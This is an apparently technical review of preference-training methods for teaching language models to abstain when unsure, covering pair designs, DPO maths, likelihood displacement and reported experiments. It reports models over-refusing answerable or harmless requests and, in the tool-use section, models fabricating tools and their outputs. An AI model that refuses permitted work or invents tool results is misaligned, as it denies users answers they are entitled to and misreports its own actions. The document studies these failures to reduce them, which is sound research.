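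### One cut-off and two kinds of pair

Suppose we sample ten answers from a model for each of three questions. All ten are correct for the first question, four for the second and none for the third. We'll call these the 10/10, 4/10 and 0/10 questions.

Cheng and colleagues build pairs that rank a correct answer above an abstention for questions labelled known, and an abstention above a wrong answer for questions labelled unknown. Under their strict cut-off, the pair for the 10/10 question favours answering, and the pairs for the 4/10 and 0/10 questions favour abstaining.

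These data never pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The four correct responses to the 4/10 question go unused, so the model can't learn from the pairs which of its guesses were right. The data also never pair an abstention with a correct answer to a partly known question. A 9/10 question yields the same kind of pair as a 0/10 question, as long as the trainer finds one wrong response to reject. The model may therefore fail to learn that it should usually answer the 9/10 question and abstain on the 0/10 question. That is acceptable if the developer wants a threshold of about 93%, but otherwise it makes over-refusal more likely.

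### Keeping abstention out of the middle

Xu and colleagues use a different pair for partly known questions. With an answer key, their rule has three cases:

| Correct samples | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All | correct answer | abstention |
| Some | correct answer | wrong answer |
| None | abstention | wrong answer |

The 4/10 question now trains the model to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones, without training it to abstain on a question it can sometimes answer. But no pair includes an abstention for any question from 1/10 to 9/10. Abstention is preferred at 0/10 and rejected at 10/10, so the data don't show at what success rate the model should switch from abstaining to answering.

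Drawing more samples widens this gap. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten samples will contain no correct answer and so produce a pair that favours abstaining. With a hundred samples, the chance falls to 0.6%. Measuring the model's knowledge more accurately therefore removes abstention pairs for the questions on which abstaining is wise.

On arithmetic, training on these pairs and the ordinary helpfulness data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74% to 90% when a correct answer should beat an abstention, from 50% to 83% when an abstention should beat a wrong answer, and from 56% to 79% when a correct answer should beat a wrong one. The test pairs followed the same three cases, so these figures don't measure how the reward model would score an abstention on a 4/10 question.

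Combining the two designs would fill the main gaps in both. For a 50% threshold, a trainer could rank correct answers above wrong ones whenever a question's samples include both. The trainer could also rank abstention above wrong answers for questions that score below 5/10, and correct answers above abstention for those that score higher. The 4/10 question would then yield two pairs, correct over wrong and abstention over wrong.

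### When the model can also read passages

Many systems search for relevant passages and give them to the model with the question, so whether the model should abstain depends on the passages as well as its memory. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sort questions into four groups according to whether the model knows the answer without help and whether the retrieved passages contain it. They sample answers without any passages and count the model as knowing the answer if the share of correct ones exceeds a cut-off. They then ask GPT-4o whether the passages contain or directly imply the answer. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators in 93 of 100 cases, compared with 76 for a search for the answer's exact wording.

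| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | true answer | abstention |
| Yes | No | true answer | abstention; wrong answer given with the passages |
| No | Yes | true answer | abstention; wrong answers given with and without the passages |
| No | No | abstention | wrong answers given with and without the passages; the true answer |

Overall accuracy was 64.1% when Sun and colleagues labelled questions by both the passages and the model's memory, 58.9% when they used the passages alone, and 45.8% when they used memory alone. This measure counts an abstention as correct if neither source has the answer. Their starting model never abstained. Training on all four quadrants made it abstain on 65.0% of the questions where it should, but its success on questions that at least one source could answer fell from 70.2% to 63.7%.

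The comparisons with wrong answers were essential. When Sun and colleagues removed them, leaving only comparisons between an abstention and the true answer, the model abstained on just 38.5% of the questions where it should have, and its precision on the questions it attempted fell from 65.5% to 53.8%. Even their full design has no comparison with a wrong answer for questions where both sources have the answer. A model trained on it may learn that it should answer those questions without learning to avoid a particular mistake.

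The oddest pair ranks an abstention above the true answer. Sun and colleagues argue that rewarding correct but unsupported answers may encourage speculation. But "the model doesn't know" means only that its success rate was below the cut-off. If the cut-off were one half, the 4/10 question would fall in this quadrant whenever the search failed, and training would make the model less likely to give a correct answer that it now gives four times in ten. This may make the model worse at recalling the fact as well as less willing to state it. None of their tests isolates this pair, so its benefit is unproven, and leaving it out seems safer.

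### When the necessary tool is missing

A model can't fulfil some requests from memory, such as finding the current time in a named town. Without a clock or a search tool, it should say that it can't find the time. In *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models often invented a tool instead and reported its supposed output. The test covers 296 tools under two conditions, in which the model has either no tools or only an irrelevant one.

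Training a model to reason about tools made it fabricate tools or their results much more often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in 34.8% of cases when it had no tools and 54.7% when it was given an irrelevant one. Reinforcement learning on synthetic tool-use tasks raised those rates to 90.2% and 100%. When Yin and colleagues repeated the training without asking the model to write out its reasoning first, the rates rose to only 41.4% and 63.6%.

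They then tried to repair the model that reasoned first, using DPO with two kinds of preference pair. When the tool was missing, the preferred response admitted this and the rejected one fabricated a call. When the tool was available, the preferred response called it correctly and the rejected one refused needlessly, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They didn't need sampling, because the trainer controls which tools the model has.

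| Model | Fabrication, no tools | Fabrication, irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO lost almost half of the gains from reinforcement learning on tool tasks, and the model still fabricated more than it had at the start. Yin and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable under current methods, which is a stronger claim than one DPO result on a small model can support. Their pairs never compare a correct tool call with an incorrect one, so the model learns when to use a tool but not how to use it well. Adding such comparisons might recover some of the lost score. The small model also had an unusually high fabrication rate to begin with.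 By comparison, Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, fabricated in 1.0% of cases without tools in its ordinary version and 4.4% in its reasoning version.

### Ranking the responses of several models

Franzone and colleagues used responses written by other models instead of sampling from the one they were going to train. Four open models each answered 100 legal questions under six conditions, three with the supporting passage among the ten supplied and three without it. An AI judge graded all 2,400 responses.

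Their rule, as described earlier, puts an attempt above an abstention when the supporting passage is present and below it when the passage is missing. If two responses both attempt an answer with the passage present, the rule compares their support from the passages, then their correctness, then their completeness, and the first difference decides the pair. Of 3,600 possible comparisons, 1,220 had a winner:

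| What decided the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Attempt beats abstention (passage present) | 610 |
| Abstention beats attempt (passage missing) | 347 |
| Support from the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

In more than three quarters of the pairs, the preference depends on whether a response abstains, and in fewer than 5% it depends on whether the response is correct. The data contain no pair that ranks an abstention above a wrong attempt when the passage is present. A model may therefore learn to attempt an answer whenever the passages look relevant, without learning to detect when it has misread them. The data also contain no pair that compares two attempts when the passage is missing, so training does not favour a cautious guess over a reckless one.

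A pair also requires the four models to behave differently. With random passages in place of the supporting one, they abstained 95% of the time, which leaves few attempts to reject. With passages chosen for similar meaning, they abstained 74% of the time, so these passages are a better source of training pairs. The judge's errors seem to be a minor problem, because repeating the grading with three other AI judges preserved 92% of the pairs and reversed only 1%.

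### The same three questions under each rule

The table below gives the pairs for the 10/10, 4/10 and 0/10 questions, where ">" means "beats". The pairs for Sun and colleagues apply if the cut-off is one half, and those for Franzone and colleagues apply if at least one model in the panel abstains and another attempts an answer.

| Rule | 10/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | correct > abstention | abstention > wrong | abstention > wrong |
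| Xu and colleagues, with answer key | correct > abstention | correct > wrong | abstention > wrong |
| Xu and colleagues, no key, wrong answers all different | correct > abstention | abstention > a sampled answer, right or wrong | abstention > wrong |
| Xu and colleagues, no key, wrong answers all the same | correct > abstention | a sampled answer, right or wrong > abstention | wrong > abstention |
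| Sun and colleagues, passages contain the answer | true answer > abstention | true answer > abstention; true answer > wrong | true answer > abstention; true answer > wrong |
| Sun and colleagues, passages lack the answer | true answer > abstention; true answer > wrong, if the passages mislead the model | abstention > wrong; abstention > true answer | abstention > wrong; abstention > true answer |
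| Franzone and colleagues, passage present | attempt > abstention | attempt > abstention | attempt > abstention |
| Franzone and colleagues, passage missing | abstention > attempt | abstention > attempt | abstention > attempt |

Without retrieval and with an answer key, the rules differ only on the 4/10 question. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the model should abstain on it, as Cheng and colleagues' pair teaches. If the penalty is half the reward, the threshold is 33% and the model should answer, but the same pair would still teach it to abstain. Trainers most need to check the pairs for partly known questions against the intended threshold. The table omits the tool pairs because their questions can't be answered from memory, so the count of correct samples is irrelevant to them.

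### Who writes the abstention

Since models seldom abstain unprompted, the trainer often has to supply the text. Cheng and colleagues used one fixed sentence, which makes abstentions easy to detect. But after DPO their model sometimes failed to reproduce the sentence accurately, and on one test set it used different wording. An exact-match search would then count an abstention as an answer. When the model had produced no abstention itself, Xu and colleagues drew on 50 sentences written by ChatGPT. Many of these gave limited computing ability as the reason for abstaining and suggested using a calculator, which suits arithmetic but would be strange in reply to a history question.

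Alternatively, the model can write the chosen responses itself. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and self-generated safety refusals in a 1.9-billion-parameter model from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. For the self-generated version, a system prompt told the model to refuse, and its refusal became the chosen response. The human-written refusals made the model refuse too much and forget other abilities, while the self-generated ones had neither effect.

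Li and colleagues attribute this to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Raising the probability of very unfamiliar wording may require larger changes to the weights, and those changes can affect unrelated prompts. The same should apply to an "I don't know" written in a style the model would never produce. The comparison is a good reason to try self-generated abstentions, but it doesn't prove that they reduce over-refusal, because it concerned safety refusals and the report gives no figures for it. Self-generated abstentions are easy to obtain, since prompting the model to admit when it doesn't know will produce some. The trainer should check that these replies don't also contain a guess.

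### Short abstentions and long answers

In Franzone and colleagues' data, abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and the attempts paired with them about 100. This difference affects training because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose DPO raises the log-probability of each token in a 12-token abstention by 0.05 and lowers that of each token in a rejected 104-token answer by the same amount. The gap between the two responses grows by 5.8, with 0.6 coming from the abstention and 5.2 from the answer. About 90% of the improvement therefore comes from making that particular answer less likely, and the model may then produce a different wrong answer instead of abstaining.

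Length also distorts tests that score a response by its total log-probability. Each extra token lowers the total, so the shorter response tends to score higher regardless of its content. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this advantage, and Franzone and colleagues did this on their legal benchmark.

They also rewrote the training pairs to make the two sides more similar in length. Where the abstention was the chosen response, they replaced it with a longer, more detailed one. Where it was the rejected response, they replaced it with an invented answer of two or three sentences. The results for Ministral-8B, an open model from the French company Mistral, look impressive:

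| Training data | Preferred response scored higher |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% |
| Original legal pairs plus general retrieval pairs | 66.0% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.8% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs plus general retrieval pairs | 84.9% |

However, replacing a rejected abstention with an invented answer removes the comparison between answering and abstaining. Before the rewriting, 451 legal training pairs trained the model not to abstain when the supporting passage was present, and 264 trained it to abstain when the passage was missing. Afterwards, only the 264 still compared answering with abstaining, and all of them favoured abstaining. The test pairs were rewritten in the same way, so the higher scores can't measure whether the model had become too ready to abstain.

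Results were more modest on an independent benchmark whose pairs Franzone and colleagues did not rewrite. Ministral-8B scored 56.8% before preference training, 73.7% after training on the original combination of legal and general pairs, and an average of 72.0% over three runs with the length-balanced version. Preference training therefore helped, but length balancing brought no further improvement. Lengthening the abstention on both sides of the data would be a fairer fix and would keep every comparison intact.

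The abstention can also be the longer response in a pair. Sun and colleagues pair a fixed 17-word abstention with reference answers that are often just a name or a date. A trainer therefore has to measure lengths in the actual pairs instead of assuming that abstentions are shorter.

### How many pairs of each type

Sun and colleagues tested how the mix of pairs affects abstention by varying the share of training questions for which abstention was the chosen response. Without any such questions, the model never abstained. Abstention improved as the share rose from 10% to 70%, then got worse as the model began to abstain too often. The best share was roughly twice the share of test questions that called for abstention, which was about 34% for Llama 2 7B. The model did well with 5,000 pairs and much worse with a fifth as many, but its performance also declined with 10,000, and Sun and colleagues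 suspect that the extra pairs added noise.

A share of 70% is not a general recommendation, because Sun and colleagues started from a model that had learned to answer even when the passages were useless. Undoing that habit probably took many abstention pairs, and a model that already abstains often would need fewer. When comparing cut-offs or sources of labels, a trainer should also keep the number of pairs of each type constant. Otherwise a stricter cut-off adds abstention pairs, and the changed mix alone may cause a rise in abstention.

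## Training on fixed pairs: DPO, reward models and ranked lists

A trainer can use preference pairs for DPO or to train a reward model for PPO. With either method, the finished model may not follow the order in the pairs.

### What DPO learns from a question the model sometimes gets right

Suppose a trainer samples many answers to one question and pairs each with "I don't know". A correct answer is the chosen response in its pair, and a wrong answer is the rejected one. Unlike a label of "known" or "unknown", these pairs preserve the model's success rate $p$, because the answer wins in a share $p$ of them. Suppose also that the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so training changes the probability of all of them by the same factor. The average DPO loss on the question is then

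$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of answering rather than abstaining. The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, which means $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing by $\beta$ and undoing the logarithm gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{answer})}{\pi_\theta(\text{abstain})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{abstain})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

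Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the same formula for human preferences, with $p$ replaced by the share of raters who prefer a response.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 20:1 in favour of answering, so it attempts 95% of questions, and $\beta = 0.1$, the value that both Cheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues used. If the model is right 40% of the time, $p/(1-p)$ is 2/3, and its tenth power is about 0.017. The odds fall to 0.35, and the model answers about 26% of the time. Because of the exponent, the answering rate depends strongly on the success rate. At a success rate of 30% the model would almost always abstain, and at 50% its behaviour wouldn't change.

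A trainer who wants more caution can give every pair with a wrong answer a weight $w$, or include it $w$ times. The bracketed term in the formula becomes $\frac{p}{w(1-p)}$, which equals 1 when $p = w/(1+w)$. A weight of 3 therefore corresponds to an answering threshold of 75%, as does an error penalty of 3 when abstaining scores 0.

| Success rate | Answers after training, equal weights | Answers after training, wrong-answer pairs weighted 3 |
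|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 95% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

With equal weights, the model starts to answer more often than it abstains at a success rate of 43%. With a weight of 3, it does so at 69%. Both figures are below the intended 50% and 75% because the trained model keeps some of the reference model's tendency to answer. Raising the weight from 3 to about 4.05 would raise the 69% threshold to 75%. A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the reference model's tendency to answer. With $\beta = 0.5$ and equal weights, the model would still answer the question with a 40% success rate nine times in ten.

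If pairs are instead labelled by a cut-off, every pair for a given question favours the same side, so the best odds of abstaining are zero or infinite. The odds the model actually reaches depend on when training stops and on what it learns from similar questions.

Users will mostly ask questions that weren't in the training data. For a new question, the relevant $p$ is the success rate over the training questions that the model can't distinguish from it. If the model can't distinguish questions with a 20% success rate from questions with an 80% success rate, and the two kinds are equally common, it will treat both as 50% questions. A model that can partly recognise its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, because DPO can then lower the probability of the wrong answers and raise that of the right ones.

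### How far real training gets

The formula describes the minimum of the loss, and real training runs usually stop well short of it. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most popular preference-trained open models scored below 60%. On one validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO had a length-adjusted accuracy of 54%, while perfect optimisation would have reached 98% at the median $\beta$ they considered.

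They then ran DPO themselves on a dataset of human preferences. When the validation loss of one model, Pythia 2.8B, was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had flipped. Training had mostly widened the gap in pairs already in the right order.

The reference model explains much of this. If it makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one, the chosen response becomes the more likely of the two only once the loss on that pair falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, it has to fall to 0.55 if a wrong answer starts out 20 times as likely as the abstention, which is easy, but to 0.22 if the wrong answer starts out a million times as likely. A stock sentence that the model has never produced could easily be a million times less likely than a short wrong answer. This is a good reason to teach the abstention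 by imitation first, as Cheng and colleagues did with half of their questions before building pairs from the other half.

A model with low ranking accuracy can still behave well, because it may never produce either of the texts it ranks wrongly. Some of the apparent errors may also come from human labels, which are noisier than labels from an answer key. But ranking accuracy has remained hard to raise in newer work. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on ranked responses, and the best of their losses raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 51.6% to only 56.7%.

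### When both responses become less likely

The DPO loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose the chosen response is an abstention whose probability falls from 5% to 1%, while the rejected response is a wrong answer whose probability falls from 30% to 0.1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.51, even though the model abstains less often. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may include other wrong answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024).

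The logarithm in the loss makes such outcomes more likely. Cutting a rejected response's probability from 1% to 0.1% widens the log-probability gap as much as raising the chosen response's probability from 5% to 50%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can therefore dominate training, and if both responses lose probability on average, that probability moves to responses that are not in the data.

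Preference training is most likely to backfire when the two responses are similar. Razin and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer the reply "No" to "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". This happens because training pushes the model along the difference between its vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other largely cancels what the words have in common, including their negative meaning, and the remainder can point toward an unrelated or opposite word.

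For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

Here $H^+$ is the sum of the vectors the model computes while processing the chosen response, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means that the two sums overlap strongly. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores. The amount of wording that differed between the two responses did not predict the size of the drop.

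DPO can sharply reduce safety refusals even when the preference data is meant only to encourage them. In one experiment, researchers sampled two responses to each harmful prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ranked refusal above compliance. The model already refused most of the prompts, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and the researchers used a second reward model to rank those. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The same procedure lowered Gemma-2B-IT's rate from 80.5% to 54.8%.

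DPO's loss doesn't depend on why a model declines, so the same thing could happen with "I don't know". Pairing an abstention with an answer is probably safer, since Razin and colleagues found that pairs with one refusal and one compliant response had lower similarity scores. The risk is greater when a trainer ranks a helpful abstention above a bare one, or a correct name above a wrong name in an otherwise identical sentence. Preferring a short abstention to a long wrong answer may also be risky, because pairs with high similarity scores often had a longer rejected response.

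Even a successful update can change the probabilities of responses outside the pair. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step that made the chosen response more likely also made other responses with a similar meaning more likely. This effect is useful when training on one wording of "I don't know" makes other wordings more likely too, but harmful when rejecting a wrong date also lowers the probability of the right one.

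### Adding a supervised loss

A common remedy is to add the loss from supervised fine-tuning, computed on the chosen response alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

An example from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) shows the benefit most clearly. A model has three possible responses, and two of them form the only preference pair in the training data. DPO's loss can reach zero when the chosen response has a probability of 0.2, the rejected one has 0 and the third, which is not in the pair, has 0.8. If the chosen response is an abstention and the other two are wrong answers, the model still answers wrongly 80% of the time. The supervised loss here is $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.6, and it reaches zero only when the chosen response has a probability of 1.

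Cheng and colleagues tested several values of $\alpha$ for two of their cut-offs. The figures are their truthful rate, which counts correct answers plus abstentions on questions labelled unknown:

| Correct samples needed to count as known | $\alpha = 0$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 74.28% | 72.39% | 72.06% | 72.31% | 72.08% |
| 10 of 10 | 66.14% | 77.89% | 76.68% | 75.55% | 75.72% |

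With the strict cut-off, adding the supervised loss with a coefficient of 0.01 raised the score by almost 12 points. Part of the gain may come from recognisable wording rather than better decisions, because the model sometimes garbled its abstention sentence without this loss. With the looser cut-off, the model produced the sentence reliably, and the supervised loss slightly reduced the score. The loss is therefore worth adding when the abstention is losing probability or is garbled, which a trainer can check by reading samples during training.

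Choosing pairs more carefully may work better than adding a supervised term. In the safety experiment, the supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. When they kept more than about 15%, the fall in refusals returned.

Later work has changed the loss itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL penalty that keep the probabilities of both responses in a pair from going to zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves the total probability of the two responses. This term seems well suited to abstention. If a wrong answer has a probability of 30% and the abstention 5%, conserving the total of 35% means that any probability taken from the wrong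 answer has to go to the abstention, not to another wrong answer. However, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

### DPO compared with imitation

Cheng and colleagues compared training methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, using TriviaQA for training and Natural Questions to test transfer. "Rightly abstained" means the model declined a question it had failed to answer correctly in at least one of ten samples.

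| Method | TriviaQA: correct | Rightly abstained | Total | Natural Questions: correct | Rightly abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 19.75% | 41.72% | 61.47% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 15.93% | 53.99% | 69.92% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 20.91% | 45.60% | 66.51% |
| Best of ten samples, chosen by a reward model | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 20.55% | 47.40% | 67.95% |
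| PPO | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 23.13% | 42.08% | 65.21% |
| Fine-tuning with an adjustable cut-off | 27.36% | 48.55% | 75.91% | 15.40% | 56.90% | 72.30% |

DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on TriviaQA and worse on Natural Questions, though it made the model answer more readily on both. On TriviaQA it added 10.7 points of correct answers and lost 7.6 points of correct abstentions. On Natural Questions it added 5.0 and lost 8.4. The results reversed because the model knew 45% of the TriviaQA questions but only 25% of those in Natural Questions, so there were fewer questions it could gain by answering and more on which it should have abstained. If the same rates of gain and loss applied elsewhere, the two methods would tie on a test where the model knew about 36% of the questions.

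The totals therefore show only that DPO made a cautious model answer more often, not that it improved the model's self-knowledge. Answering more often helps if a model declines too much, and the supervised model wrongly declined 19.24% of all TriviaQA questions, or more than two in five of those it could answer. But the total counts a needless abstention the same as a wrong answer. A developer who cares far more about wrong answers might still prefer the supervised model, which answered only 6% of questions wrongly. On questions about invented entities, which no model could answer, both models scored 98%.

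DPO can also remove most of the caution that supervised training has instilled. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, repeated the design with questions about images, counting a question as known if at least seven of ten samples were correct. The model knew 60% of the test questions:

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Correct | Rightly abstained | Total |
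|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% |
| DPO, starting from the supervised model | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 58.3% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% |

CPO drops DPO's reference model, and ORPO combines a supervised loss with a comparison of odds. Both kept more abstentions than DPO but far fewer than supervised fine-tuning. The pattern was the same in a larger model with 13 billion parameters, where correct abstentions fell from 39.1% to 6.7% after DPO.

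The repeated abstention text is a likely cause. In roughly 60% of the pairs, the preferred response was an answer and the rejected one was a stock abstention. The answers differed from question to question while the abstention barely changed, so DPO could reduce its loss on all of those pairs by making the abstention less likely everywhere. Song and colleagues don't test this, but training on varied abstentions or a more even mix of pairs would be an easy way to check. When they put worked examples in the prompt, CPO and ORPO overtook supervised fine-tuning, with totals of 67.3% and 66.5% against 64.4%, so the best method also depends on how people will prompt the model.

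DPO has a similar effect on safety refusals. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained by imitation to refuse harmful requests in Hausa also refused 40.5% of harmless ones. Adding DPO cut that to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test.

### Reward models trained on abstention pairs

Xu and colleagues used a reward model and PPO instead of DPO. They first fitted the reward model to ordinary helpfulness pairs and then to pairs that also included abstentions. Its average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 84.3% on arithmetic and also improved on GSM8K, as described earlier. But its accuracy at ranking a correct GSM8K answer above a wrong one fell from 73.0% to 69.1%, so the improvement on GSM8K came entirely from comparisons with an abstention.

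They then trained Llama 2-Chat 7B against each reward model, using the same prompts. The table gives the shares of correct and wrong answers, and abstentions make up the rest:

| Training | Arithmetic: correct / wrong | GSM8K: correct / wrong | TriviaQA: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% / 59.4% | 24.6% / 73.8% | 58.9% / 38.8% |
| PPO, reward model without abstention pairs | 27.4% / 40.9% | 17.4% / 57.1% | 51.7% / 36.7% |
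| PPO, reward model with abstention pairs | 31.9% / 11.9% | 17.0% / 40.4% | 50.1% / 18.1% |
| PPO, fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 27.6% / 32.4% | 8.6% / 40.4% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic | 52.4% / 37.8% | 4.7% / 15.5% | not reported |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. On TriviaQA, the added pairs halved the errors and lowered correct answers by under two points. On arithmetic, the model gave more correct answers and less than a third as many wrong ones. Ordinary preference training lowered correct answers on TriviaQA by seven points and errors by only two.

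Supervised fine-tuning produced the most correct arithmetic answers, presumably because the model was imitating its own correct solutions. On GSM8K, however, the same model abstained on about 80% of the problems and solved only 4.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and say that their own method generalises better, but the comparison is unfair. They fine-tuned the supervised model on arithmetic alone, while the PPO model also trained on GSM8K questions, without the answers. The result is good evidence that a model that learns to abstain by imitation on one task can abstain too often on another. It provides little evidence on whether PPO would have avoided this with the same training questions.

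### Training on all three levels

Xu and colleagues define a three-level order, but each question contributes only one pair. A trainer can instead put a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer to the same question into a single loss. The usual way is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response from the whole list and then the best of those that remain:

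$$P(\text{correct} \succ \text{abstain} \succ \text{wrong}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_a}+e^{r_w}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_w}}$$

With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the two factors are 0.67 and 0.73, so this order has a probability of 0.49. Replacing each reward with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ turns the formula into a loss on the language model. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the term $Z(x)$, which cannot be calculated, cancels at every stage, as it does in DPO, and that a list of two responses gives exactly the DPO loss.

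In practice, the list adds something only for partly known questions, where some of the ten samples are correct and others are wrong. If all ten are correct, there is no wrong answer to rank last, and if none are correct, the trainer has to supply the correct answer from an answer key.

A list with one response of each kind also doesn't show how often the model is right, because a question with a 10% success rate produces the same list as one with 90%. Suppose again that the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The Plackett-Luce loss is then lowest when the reward for abstaining exceeds the reward for answering by $\log\sqrt{2}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and starting odds of 20:1 in favour of answering, the model ends up answering 38% of the time, whatever its success rate. If the trainer splits the list into three pairs instead, the pair that favours answering cancels the one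 that favours abstaining, and the model still answers 95% of the time, again whatever its success rate.

Including every sampled answer restores the missing information but creates ties. With four correct answers, one abstention and six wrong answers, 17,280 strict rankings fit the three-level order, and an exact loss has to add up their probabilities. *Mult-DPO* (2026), written for recommender systems, calls computing this sum directly infeasible even for sets of moderate size. It instead uses an upper bound on the exact loss, which needs less computation and, according to *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), can handle several levels of preference. The type of loss still affects how many samples must be correct before the model switches from abstaining to answering. With ten samples and no starting preference for answering, the switch would come between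 six and seven correct samples under the exact list loss, and at five under separate pairs.

Separate pairs are simpler, and their weights can set the threshold directly. Haldar and colleagues weight comparisons by position in the list and by distance between ranks. For three levels, their scheme gives a weight of 2/9 to a correct answer over abstention, 3/9 to abstention over a wrong answer, and 4/9 to a correct answer over a wrong one. In a DPO loss with equal numbers of each pair, the first two weights would favour abstention by 3 to 2. A scheme designed for general rankings can therefore make a model more cautious without anyone choosing a threshold.

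Margins can also express how much better one response is than another. A loss can penalise the squared distance between the actual reward gap and a target, say 1 for correct over abstention and 3 for abstention over wrong. If the model can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones and the pairs reflect its success rate $p$, the loss is lowest when the reward gap between answering and abstaining is $p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 3$. This is the expected score from answering with an error penalty of 3, and it is positive when $p$ is above 75%. Subtracting the same margins inside DPO's logistic loss lowers that threshold to about 57%, so a trainer who copied the error penalty into the margin would get a model that answers at much lower success rates than intended.

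Evidence that lists work better than pairs is modest, and it doesn't involve abstention. Haldar and colleagues ranked five ordinary responses to each prompt and compared pairwise DPO with the Plackett-Luce version over the same number of training steps. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation between the model's ranking and the target ranking (1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.03 before training to 0.100 with DPO and 0.113 with the list version. Training with their own losses raised the correlation to 0.149 and 0.165.

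### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No one appears to have tested whether ranking abstention between correct and wrong answers works better than leaving it out of the pairs. Xu and colleagues came closest by comparing training with and without abstention pairs, but the data they added also contained pairs that rank correct answers above wrong ones, which could explain some of the fall in errors. In the comparison described earlier, Sun and colleagues removed pairs with wrong answers and found that abstention got worse, but they kept the abstentions themselves.

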